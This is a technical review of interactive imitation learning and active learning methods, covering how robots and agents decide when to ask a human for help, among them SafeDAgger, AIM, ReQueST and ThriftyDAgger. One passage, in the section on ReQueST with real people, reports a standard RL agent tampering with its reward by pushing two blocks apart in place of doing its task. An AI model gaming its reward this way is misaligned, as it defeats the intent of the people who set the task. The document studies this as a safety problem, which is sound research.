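Zhang and Cho expect the estimator's task to be easier to learn than driving, because it only involves recognising difficult situations, not choosing what to do in them. Judging by sample pictures, their estimator relied mainly on whether other cars were nearby and whether the car was entering a sharp curve. However, its input comes from the last convolutional layer of the driving network, so it can't use any information that the network has discarded by that layer.

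The whole algorithm works like this:

1. Let the reference driver drive, and record two collections of states with its actions, a driving set and a check set.
2. Train the driving network on the driving set, and the estimator on both.
3. Let the driving network drive, but give control to the reference driver wherever the estimator predicts that the state is unsafe.
4. Add the states that the estimator flagged, with the reference driver's actions, to the driving set. Discard the rest.
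5. Retrain both networks as in step 2 and go back to step 3.

The program uses the same prediction to decide when to hand over control and which collected states to have labeled. Handing over control gets the car past a bend the network can't yet manage and onto the road beyond, and the reference driver has to label only the flagged states. The stored answers stay useful as the driving network improves, because the program can compare the network's new steering angles with them and update the estimator's labels without asking again.

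### The racing results

Zhang and Cho trained a driving network with plain imitation learning, then tested it on three tracks it had not seen. The network drove poorly by itself. When the estimator could hand control to the reference driver, the car drove perfectly, and the reference driver was in charge 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it.

After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the network drove perfectly by itself, while DAgger improved much more slowly. The estimator also handed over control less each round, although the threshold stayed the same.

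SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 training examples in the three rounds. DAgger's examples were picked at random from up to 390,000 states collected per round. The experiment therefore compares flagged states with random ones at an equal number of examples, and the network learned more from the flagged ones. It is weaker evidence about the number of queries, since DAgger needed answers only for the states it kept. Only SafeDAgger let the reference driver step in during data collection, so the driving also differed.

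Zhang and Cho suggest that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the tolerance rises gradually until every state counts as safe. The network would then do all the driving, as in DAgger. But the filter would discard every state, so the argument seems to work only if the filter is switched off.

The reference driver was a rule-based program that read the car's exact position, speed and distance from other cars from the simulator. It could take control at any of the 30 decisions a second and give it back at the next. A person would need some notice. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the estimator to predict the difference one second ahead and saw a similar trend, though a second is very little time for someone who wasn't watching the road.

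### The same estimator with a person in charge

In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested SafeDAgger's rule on a real robot with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. It had learned from 20 demonstrations and didn't learn any more during the test. Without help, it failed all ten attempts. With SafeDAgger's estimator deciding when the supervisor took over and when the robot resumed, it succeeded in two.

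In five of the eight failures, the robot ran out of its 15 permitted actions because the estimator kept ending the supervisor's turns before the cloth was in a state the robot could manage. Hoque and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't need an estimate while a person is in control, because it can compare the person's action with the one it would have chosen. In their version, the robot uses the estimator only to decide when to ask, and resumes control when the true difference between the two actions falls below a second, stricter threshold. With this version, the robot succeeded in eight out of ten attempts.

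The other failures, three with SafeDAgger's rule and two with the new one, happened because the estimator didn't trigger a request for help when the robot's action was far from what the supervisor would have done. Measuring the true difference during a takeover can't fix this, since no takeover happens.

### AIM

SafeDAgger's basic estimator scores each state by the agent's action in that state, so it may miss trouble a few seconds away. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train an estimator meant to detect such trouble earlier. Their method, AIM, learns a function Q(s, a), which should be high if an expert would want to step in when the agent takes action a in state s. Q has the same form as a value function in reinforcement learning, but the agent receives no reward.

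In every state the expert has labelled, the target for the expert's own action is −1. The target for the agent's current action is +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance ε. The loss is the average over these states of

[Q(s, a_expert) + 1]² + f · [Q(s, a_agent) − 1]²,

where f is 1 if ‖a_agent − a_expert‖² is greater than ε and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the expert once steered 0.6 at the hairpin, where the agent steers 0.1. The difference is well outside the tolerance, so training pushes the score of the agent's action towards +1. Some rounds later the agent steers 0.58. Now f is 0, so training no longer pushes the score up. The agent's action is also very close to the expert's, whose target is −1, so its score falls. The agent becomes less likely to ask about the hairpin, without any new answers from the expert.

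These targets exist only in labelled states. To extend the warnings, AIM adds a temporal-difference term, which ties each state to the one that follows:

[Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]²,

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is 0.99. It applies to the agent's own driving as well as to the expert's. By itself, this term would give a state one step before a score of 1 a score of 0.99. Twenty steps before, or four seconds on the kart track, it would be 0.82. The agent can then ask on the approach to a dangerous bend instead of in the middle of it. As printed, the formula uses the most alarming action in the next state, not the one the agent would choose, which should make the estimator err on the side of asking.

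Without this term, the agent's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

AIM sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for the agent's stored states and updates it during training. The expert can still end up providing more than 5% of the steps, because after taking over they stay in control until the agent's proposed action is within ε of theirs. In the driving simulator, the expert provided 24% of all steps.

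Cai and colleagues say the agent asks less as it improves because the scores fall. Falling scores can't be the whole explanation, since a percentile falls with them, just as CRSAIL's R would if the agent kept resetting it. The number of requests can fall because the store still contains states from earlier, worse driving, and the human's share of the work also falls because each takeover ends sooner.

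AIM asked for help less often as it trained on a simple test road with a row of traffic cones and one roadblock on a straight stretch. After 2,000 training steps, it asked only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 it had stopped asking at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it didn't ask at all. ThriftyDAgger was still asking at both the cones and the roadblock.

### AIM against ThriftyDAgger

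Cai and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, with at most 2,000 steps of expert help in each. In MetaDrive, the agent drives through heavy traffic, and the test roads differ from the training ones. In MiniGrid, the agent finds its way through a series of rooms and doors but sees only nearby squares. Success rates are averages over five runs, using the best version of the agent from each.

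| Task | Method | Expert steps | All steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58 |
| | AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82 |
| MiniGrid | EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 5,600 | 38 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 7,400 | 42 |
| | AIM | 400 | 4,400 | 63 |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time in MetaDrive and 78% in MiniGrid. AIM led ThriftyDAgger by 24 points in MetaDrive, far more than the standard deviation of 3 to 6 points between runs. In MiniGrid, AIM did better than ThriftyDAgger with a fifth as much help.

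In MetaDrive, the expert provided 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so AIM's benefit came from where it asked for help rather than from asking for a smaller share of it. Cai and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on only the answers AIM had requested. These agents did about as well as agents trained on the answers of an expert who had watched the whole time and stepped in at will.

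The expert in AIM's experiments was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, and no people took part. This matters more for AIM than for most methods because AIM is supposed to reproduce how humans decide when to step in. It learns this partly from two initial runs in which the expert watches and intervenes unasked. The simulated expert intervened whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than ε, so AIM learned to reproduce a formula. A person might overlook a harmless difference, or take the wheel early because the lorry in front looks unsteady. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion, 2023) gives some evidence that training with a program can be enough, since its request policy was trained with a path planner as the expert and also worked with a real person.

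### What the agent loses without a pool

*A Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2020) notes that without a pool, the learner judges each example independently. This does little harm while the distribution of scores stays the same, but more when it changes. For example, an agent that uses up its 50 questions on the first lap of a new track has none left for better questions on the second.

It is also harder to ask about a variety of pictures, because an agent with a fixed threshold asks about every hairpin picture whose score exceeds it. *Active Learning for Deep Neural Networks on Edge Devices* (2021) describes the same difficulty in choosing varied batches from a stream, where the learner can compare a new example with only some of the others.

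Saran and colleagues recover much of this variety by comparing each new example with those already in the batch. Their method, VeSSAL, represents an example by the gradient g that it would produce with the model's own guess as its label, as in Khosravani and Zilles's method. It then computes

v(x) = g(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g(x),

where Σ adds up the products g·gᵀ for the examples chosen so far. The score v is high when the gradient is long or points in a direction that the batch doesn't yet cover. Suppose hairpin pictures and chicane pictures have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. If the batch contains one of each, a further picture of either kind scores 1. If it contains ten hairpins and one chicane, another hairpin scores 0.1 and another chicane still scores 1.

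VeSSAL has no fixed threshold. It asks for a label with probability

p(x) = q · v(x) / (average v over the stream so far),

where q is the share of examples it is allowed to ask about. The division keeps the average probability close to q even though every choice changes the scores. When Saran and colleagues multiplied v by a fixed number instead, the method asked far too often or far too rarely, and it often spent most of its questions early in the stream.

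On four image datasets, VeSSAL did better overall than every method in the comparison except BADGE, which selects from the whole pool. With the images in random order, the two needed about the same number of labels. When the images arrived in an order that changed gradually, VeSSAL did slightly worse. An agent would probably lose more by working without the pool, because the classifier in these tests had no influence on which images came next, images passed over in one round were available again in the next, and the program had the number of images still to come.

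Knowing the length of the stream makes it possible to keep to an exact budget. With B questions in total, b of them used, and t of n examples seen, VeSSAL sets

q = (B − b) / (n − t).

If a learner has used 35 of its 50 questions after 400 of 1,000 examples, it lowers the rate at which it asks questions to 15/600, or 2.5%. A robot seldom knows how many decisions remain, so it can only aim for a given rate.

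### Answers only where the estimator asked

A learned estimator selects which states the human labels and then trains on those labels, a weakness that a distance score doesn't have.

Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 states, and its action is unsafe in 100 of them. The estimator flags 80 of these and 90 safe ones, so the human answers 170 questions. The answers reveal the 90 false alarms, and retraining can correct them. But nobody labels the 20 unsafe states that the estimator missed, so in the labelled data it appears to have caught every unsafe state.

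The mistakes in those 20 states can then persist. SafeDAgger's filter discards the states, so the driving network doesn't learn the right action there and the estimator doesn't learn to flag them. Sometimes a miss leads to a worse state a moment later, which the estimator does flag. AIM's temporal-difference term can then raise the scores of the states that led to it. That may partly explain why AIM does so much worse without the term, but Cai and colleagues measured success on the road, not how many unsafe states the estimator missed.

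### Separate data

Zhang and Cho's check set offers some protection. The reference driver recorded it before the estimator existed, so the estimator did not influence which states it contains. It stays in the training data in every round, and its labels are updated as the driving network changes. If the network gets worse at ordinary bends, the check set will show it.

The check set can't show what happens in places where the reference driver never goes. Zhang and Cho report no test without it, so how much it helped is unclear.

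### Random checks

A more direct remedy is for the agent to ask occasionally in states that the estimator classifies as safe. In the example above, 830 states go unflagged. If the agent asks about a random 5% of them, that adds about 42 questions, which on average uncover one of the 20 misses. Each of these answers represents 20 similar states, so the program should give it 20 times the weight of an answer that the agent was certain to request. In general, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of getting the answer. With these weights, the labelled data represent all 1,000 states correctly on average, but if misses are rare, it takes many questions to find even a few of them.

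Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, tested random checks with a different kind of estimator. Their robot keeps an interval around its own action that should contain the expert's action 90% of the time, and it asks for help when the interval gets too wide. Whatever the width, the expert also gives the right action at random in 20% of the steps. After each answer, the robot changes the interval's width parameter w by

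(γ / p) · (m − 0.1),

where γ is a step size, p is the probability that the robot would get an answer at that step, and m is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. With γ = 0.01, a random check (p = 0.2) that finds the expert outside widens the interval by 0.045, and one that finds the expert inside narrows it by 0.005. If the robot was certain to ask (p = 1), the changes are 0.009 and 0.001. On average, the interval therefore moves as it would if the expert labelled every step.

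In the long run, the interval contains the expert's action 90% of the time, whatever the sequence of states. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a real task may end before this guarantee means much.

ConformalDAgger was tested on experts who change their minds. A simulated robot learned to put a cup in one place, and after five rounds the expert wanted it somewhere else. The robot couldn't detect the change from the states, which looked the same as before. In the first round after the change, the share of steps taken by the expert rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It rose only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, and SafeDAgger also asked too little. LazyDAgger asked even more than ConformalDAgger. When the expert didn't change, all the methods behaved similarly.

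Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and a person guiding it by remote control. The robot had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard in one straight stroke, and the person then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch and learned a clear zigzag. With SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, it asked for only slightly more help and learned the zigzag less well.

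The other methods also received random answers in the simulation, but they used them only for retraining after a round. Random checks helped most when the robot used them immediately to update its uncertainty estimate. This result doesn't show that random checks would fix SafeDAgger's missed warnings. ConformalDAgger's interval has the same width in every state. It measures the robot's recent errors, so it can reveal that the expert's habits have changed but not that the agent mishandles one particular bend.

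### Estimators that don't train on their own requests

The problem disappears if the answers don't influence the estimator. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes a boundary from the expert's runs before training starts and doesn't change it afterwards. For each moment of a run, a program calculates a region that should contain the expert's state, allowing for some variation at the start. Together, these regions form a tube. The agent calls the expert when its state is too far from the centre of the tube, and takes over again when the state is back near the centre. These decisions don't depend on how much the agent's action differs from the expert's.

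On four simulated control tasks with programs as the experts, control switched between agent and expert less often than with LazyDAgger or EnsembleDAgger, and the agents earned similar rewards. The results also depended less on the exact thresholds than LazyDAgger's did. But if the tube is too narrow, the expert is in control nearly all the time, and the agent learns little more than it would from demonstrations. If the tube is too wide, the agent stops asking before it has learned the task. The method also depends on how far into the run the agent is, so a kart that takes a bend perfectly but two seconds late may count as outside the tube.

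Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use an estimator that other people had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks. It watches the camera pictures, reads a description of the task, and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in two cases:

- Progress has fallen almost continuously over the last 75 estimates and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak, for instance because the robot has dropped something.
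- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 estimates, for instance because the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The estimator and these settings stay fixed while the robot learns. Settings that Li and colleagues chose on a single simulated task didn't carry over reliably to other tasks, but settings chosen on several tasks together did. They used one set of settings chosen this way for all their experiments, including four tasks on a real robot arm with people as the experts. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot succeeded without help, before training and after two rounds of training. Diff-DAgger, Lee and colleagues' method, uses the diffusion penalty.

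| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Empty a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so a gap of 5 or 10 points could easily be due to chance. Still, Reward-DAgger had the best or joint best result on three of the four tasks and improved on all of them. The other two methods often called for help in runs that were going well, particularly in the early rounds.

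The drawback is that help comes late. A kart's progress, for example, starts to fall only after the kart has gone over the edge. In simulation, on two tasks not used to choose the settings, the robot asked for help in failing runs after an average of 35% and 41% of the time allowed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it asks, and that the method suits neither high-risk work nor failures that are hard to undo.

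## Can the agent ask about states it has never visited?

Reward-DAgger may let the kart go over the edge before asking for help. A pool doesn't solve this problem. It contains only states that somebody has reached, so a person can't judge a crash until some run has ended in one. Nobody wants an agent to try harmful things just to find out that they are bad. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to one's boss.

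Instead of selecting queries from a pool, a generative model can construct hypothetical states, or whole stretches of behaviour, for a person to judge. This is called query synthesis. Baum and Lang's attempt at it failed because their program generated characters that nobody could read.

### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) presents ReQueST, a system that lets an agent learning a reward from a person's labels ask about states it has never visited. The name stands for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

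Besides safety, another reason to construct questions is that the states an agent usually encounters may not show what the person wants. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem as an example, in which a train will hit the people on its track unless the driver diverts it to another. Suppose one driver always minimises the number of people hit, and another never diverts the train towards anybody. Both divert it if the other track is empty, and both stay on course if the other track has more people on it. No number of labels on such cases would distinguish the two drivers. The agent has to ask about a case with five people on the train's track and one on the other, even if it has never encountered one.

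ReQueST works like this:

1. Collect runs without the person's help. Use them to train a model of the states in which runs start, and a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Construct four hypothetical runs, one for each of the objectives below.
3. Ask the person to label every step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train a committee of classifiers on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the committee's predictions.
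5. Let the agent act, using the dynamics model and the learned reward to plan.

Each label has a fixed value, and the learned reward for a step is

R = p(good) · R_good + p(neutral) · R_neutral + p(unsafe) · R_unsafe,

where the probabilities are averages over the committee.

Nobody can compute how much an answer would improve the agent's later performance in a realistic task, so each hypothetical run maximises one of four substitutes:

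- The committee's disagreement. The formula is equivalent to the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Chen and colleagues use.
- The predicted reward. This finds behaviour that the committee wrongly rates as good. Singh and colleagues' robot also asks about apparent successes, but only ones it has already reached.
- The predicted reward with its sign reversed. This adds unsafe states to the training data, since ordinary runs contain few of them.
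- The distance from the runs that already have labels. This helps most early on, when the committee's disagreement is a poor guide to what it doesn't know.

To act, the agent predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and adds up the learned rewards along each one. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

### Realistic or informative questions

A program that only maximises one of these objectives may construct something impossible. ReQueST therefore also takes into account how likely a run τ is according to its models,

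p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …,

and looks for the run that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J is the objective and λ sets how much realism counts. The table shows made-up values for three hypothetical runs of the kart.

| Run | J | log p | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lap | 0.1 | −5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Sliding sideways at the edge | 0.8 | −20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
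| Hovering above the track | 1.0 | −60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −5.00 |

When λ is zero, the agent asks about a hovering kart, which will never occur and which a person can't sensibly judge. When λ is 0.1, it asks about an ordinary lap and learns almost nothing. Only at the middle setting does it ask the useful question. Unrealistic queries are a real problem, since *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* includes incomprehensible constructed pictures from a car-racing game.

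Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on classifying handwritten digits, navigating a flat map and playing the video game Car Racing. The baselines, adapted from earlier work, asked about runs from the training environment. In a test environment with different starting states, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as the baselines'. On the navigation task, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. The baselines didn't learn about any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

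Constructed questions did no better than questions about real runs when training and test runs started in the same way, presumably because the real runs already covered the states that mattered. Programs did all the labelling, so the experiments don't show how a person would cope with odd pictures. The dynamics model was trained on runs of random actions, which could wreck a physical robot before it asked anything. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

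### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this in a three-dimensional arena. The agent has a first-person view and has to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, under instructions to go everywhere without falling. Their 15,000 runs, each up to 15 seconds long, trained a dynamics model that generates video. A contractor then watched generated clips and drew a curve for each, high where the agent was close to an apple and lowest where it was too close to the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For another 200 clips, the program searched for actions with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

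People spent 10 hours on the drawing and 160 on the exploring, so the questions took only 6% of their time. If people have to supply the data for the generative model, choosing questions carefully can save little of their time.

Training ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard algorithm on the true reward. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, whereas all the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. But ReQueST's agent was less capable. It ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent that moved at random ate one.

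Rahtz and colleagues also removed every run with a fall from the data, then trained new models on the remaining runs and collected new curves. The agent was still about as safe as before because people had marked the approach to the edge as bad. But some dangers have no approach that people could mark. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

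Another version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and it learned to push them apart to keep its reward high instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's agent learned its reward from the curves, in which touching a block counted as bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. It still sometimes touched the blocks, mostly in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

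The type of answer also mattered. With the labels good, neutral and unsafe instead of curves, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, and the others gave no information about how to reach one.

### When the generated video breaks down

Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor video caused most of the reward model's mistakes. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and in long clips the scene sometimes broke up into patches of colour. If a run began with the blocks out of sight, the dynamics model put them in arbitrary places.

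Contractors were told to draw zero wherever they couldn't tell what was happening. An empty stretch of floor also gets zero, so if the video blurs a danger beyond recognition, the agent may learn that nothing is wrong. More data helped, but a model trained on 100,000 runs still had these faults to some extent. Rahtz and colleagues expected progress in image generation to help, and their dynamics model, with 50 million parameters, was small by today's standards.

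They also had no reliable way to check a reward model before using it. Its error on held-out clips predicted the agent's performance poorly, so they chose the model's settings by running the agent in the real arena. If the arena had a real cliff, those runs would expose the agent to the danger the method is meant to avoid.

### EARLY

An agent can avoid generating pictures by describing the kind of episode it wants and leaving the rest to the person. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, EARLY, for agents that learn from both reward and demonstrations. In the experiments, the agent specifies only where the episode should start.

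After each run, the agent computes

u = average over the run of |r_t + Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)|.

Each term compares the return the agent expected at one step with the reward it received plus the return it expected one step later. If it expected 50, received −1 and then expected 20, the error is 31. The agent keeps the starting states and scores of its last 20 runs. When the latest score ranks above a cutoff, set at roughly the top 35 to 55% depending on the task, the agent asks for a demonstration from the most uncertain of those starting states.

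EARLY therefore still picks from a small pool of starting states, all of which the agent has visited. But the demonstration can pass through states the agent has never reached, including the goal.

Hou and colleagues tested EARLY on three tasks in which the agent steers around obstacles to a goal, with a budget of 60 demonstrations from a path-planning program. On the easiest task, EARLY reached the expert's level after about 40,000 steps of practice. A method that asks about isolated states took 80,000, and one that receives all its demonstrations in advance, from random starting points, took 97,000. On the two harder tasks, only EARLY reached the expert's level.

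Then 18 people demonstrated the easiest task with a joystick, using each method in turn. EARLY's agents took 54,000 steps on average, compared with 69,000 for isolated states and 93,000 when people chose the starting points. EARLY also took less than half as much of people's time as letting them choose, and 28% as much as asking about isolated states, which requires resetting the scene repeatedly. Participants found EARLY less mentally demanding than either alternative.

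The 18 people had different ideas about what the agent needed. Nine spread their starting points evenly, four looked for critical positions with several equally good routes, and the other five chose at random at least part of the time.

It is unclear how much of the faster learning came from EARLY's choice of starting points. The method that collected demonstrations in advance used a different learning algorithm, and Hou and colleagues report no version of EARLY that asks for demonstrations from random starting states. They also assume that the person can start a demonstration exactly where the agent asks, which is easy on a screen but often not with a physical robot.

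### What a pool can't contain

Constructing good questions requires a good generative model, so it matters how much an agent loses by choosing from a pool of existing examples instead. Sharma (2026) answers this for linear classifiers in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (membership queries are questions about examples that the learner constructs). A linear classifier takes an example, which is a list of n numbers, multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change the sign, so only the example's direction from the origin matters.

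A pool can match constructed questions if the distribution of examples meets two conditions:

- Every small cone of directions, or the cone opposite it, has some chance of turning up.
- No flat slice through the origin has a positive probability, so examples never pile up exactly on a possible boundary between yes and no.

The learner can then reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ using on the order of

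n · log³ n · log(n/(εδ))

labels, whatever the distribution. Apart from factors that are logarithmic in n, this is as good as constructing the questions.

In the proof, the learner computes the question it would construct, then waits for an example that points in almost the same direction. An example that points the opposite way also works, with the answer reversed. If the constructed question is very close to the boundary, the substitute may fall on the wrong side, so Sharma adapts an existing algorithm to tolerate wrong answers near the boundary.

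If the pool lacks the informative directions, constructing examples can require far fewer labels than choosing them from the pool. Suppose all the examples fall into 256 small clusters, and the right answer is either yes in every cluster or no in exactly one. Each answer about a real example settles only one cluster, so the learner may need at least 128 answers to get the error rate below about one in a thousand, even with an unlimited pool. If it can construct examples outside the clusters, each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, and nine answers are enough. In general, reaching an error rate of ε can take about 1/ε labels from the pool but only about log(1/ε) labels for constructed examples, the same difference as between random labels and binary search for the steering threshold.

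### How large the pool has to be

When both conditions hold, the informative directions turn up eventually. But for any pool of unlabelled examples whose size is fixed in advance, some distribution in three or more dimensions makes these directions so rare that the pool will probably miss them. For a pool of a million examples, Sharma constructs a distribution in which they have a total probability of one in 100 million. The pool then has about a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the learner needs at least 1/(10ε) labels. The distribution depends on the pool size, so the theorem doesn't imply that any single distribution is hard for pools of every size.

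Even in the easy case where all directions are equally likely, the number of unlabelled examples Sharma's procedure needs grows exponentially with n, while other methods need only about n/ε. The procedure proves that few labels can be enough, but it isn't a practical way to learn.

However, the theory assumes that a person can answer any constructed question. Questions from a pool are at least about something that occurred, but Sharma points out that a constructed input may be malformed or ambiguous, or may correspond to no real state.

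The main theorems also assume that the answers are noise-free. Sharma extends the label bound to answers that are each wrong independently with probability at most β < 1/2. The learner asks about several nearby examples and takes the majority answer. This multiplies the number of labels by a logarithmic factor and by 1/(1 − 2β)². The second factor is about 2.8 if a fifth of the answers are wrong. Errors that concentrate on the rare, informative directions remain an open problem.

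The theorems also don't cover an agent whose choices alter its pool, because they assume that examples always come from the same distribution. Sharma leaves open whether such an agent could learn with as few labels, but gives a two-dimensional example in which control over the next state helps a great deal. There are 1,024 possible rules, and ten answers can identify the right one. A learner with a fixed pool has to inspect at least about 1,600 states to succeed 90% of the time, while a learner that can produce any state to ask about needs only ten. A kart has much less control than the second learner, because it must drive to a state before it can ask about it.

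## How should an agent ration a person's time?

An agent that has found a good question still has to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting somebody for. A budget or a threshold leaves that judgement to the designer. The alternative is to assign a penalty to each question and have the agent compare it with the expected benefit of the answer.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient, and after 200 patients the difference between the treatments is tiny. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't help decide whether to continue, because it assumes that observing rewards is free.

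In active reinforcement learning, looking at a reward costs c. At each step the agent picks an action and also decides whether to observe the reward for it. Its return is the sum over all steps of

r_t − c · i_t,

where i_t is 1 if the agent pays to observe the reward r_t and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that the agent doesn't observe still count, so an agent that never looks may do badly without finding out.

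### When an answer is worth its price

Suppose the kart's usual line round the track earns 0.5 points a lap. A new line earns either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability, and one paid observation would settle which. The new line averages 0.45, so an agent that can't look should stay with the old one. An agent that looks will keep the new line if it earns 0.8 and otherwise go back to 0.5, which averages 0.65. Each later lap is therefore worth 0.15 more, while the trial lap itself loses 0.05 on average. With n laps left, the observation is worth

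0.15 · (n − 1) − 0.05.

The answer is worth 14.8 points with 100 laps left and 1.3 points with ten. If asking deducts 2 points, the agent should ask only when it has at least 15 laps to go. If the new line could earn only 0.4 or 0.1, the answer would be worth nothing because the agent would stay with the old line either way, but an agent that asks wherever it is uncertain would still ask.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*, Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020) draw two consequences from this rule. When an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that passes up a question learns nothing new and has less time left to use an answer. An agent should also never ask about the reward of something it can't avoid, such as the opening position in chess.

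The calculation gets hard when rewards are noisy. One more observation rarely changes the agent's choice, so an agent that considers only the value of the next answer stops asking too early. Planning over every possible sequence of answers means considering on the order of 100 million cases for two options and 100 rounds. Krueger and colleagues' shortcut estimates m, the number of answers in a row needed to change the agent's choice. With a penalty of c per question, the agent keeps asking as long as c · m is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the option that currently looks best. In simulations this never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance was more robust to changes in the penalty.

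For larger problems they set the number of questions about an action to

N = k · E · V / c,

where V is the value per episode of knowing the reward, E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to ask. With V = 0.15, c = 2 and k = 1, the kart would ask seven or eight times with 100 laps left, and at most once with ten. This worked well in a test environment full of unavoidable states, where V is zero. In another environment the agent earned more but asked so often that it ended up worse off.

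The usual exploration methods don't work here because an agent using them never asks, as Schulze and Evans explain. An optimistic agent raises its estimates of uncertain rewards and then plans as if they were correct. Thompson sampling draws one plausible environment at random and plans as if it were real. In both cases the agent treats its environment as known, so it expects no benefit from asking.

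Their own algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates futures in which the agent asks for an answer and then uses it. On 25 small random problems with c = 0.5, it earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for an agent that always asks about the first few tries of every action. On their largest problem, with ten states and 250 steps, the simpler agent earned 42.9 and BAMCP++ earned 32.9, probably because BAMCP++ couldn't simulate enough futures. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025) replaces the calculation with a confidence test. The agent requests a reward when its confidence is low and otherwise estimates it with a learned model.

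The price rule is simpler when a question's only benefit is preventing a mistake. In *PACT* (2026), one version of an assistive robot asks when its estimated probability of needing to ask exceeds c_ask / c_err, the cost of an interruption divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as an interruption, the threshold is 10%.

A budget also implies a price, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls a shadow price. Suppose the answers to five questions are worth 14, 9, 4, 2 and 1, and the person has time for two. Any price between 4 and 9 selects the same two questions as the budget. But to set the price in advance, the agent has to estimate what future questions will be worth. Outside simulations, the value of even one answer is hard to measure. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model assistants, avoids this problem by posing each decision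 as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, work from a budget, and they define the person's burden so that it includes the interruption itself:

burden = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers in a run, I is the number of actions the person takes in each one, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, counted in actions. If L is large, the number of takeovers matters most, so their method limits that.

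The robot asks for help when either its novelty score or its risk score is too high. Novelty is the same measure as EnsembleDAgger's doubt, computed here from five networks. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it carries on. The target for Q is 1 in a goal state and, in any other state, 0.9999 times the value of Q one step later. The risk score is meant to catch bottlenecks like the narrow bridge, which are familiar to the robot but where a small mistake can cause failure.

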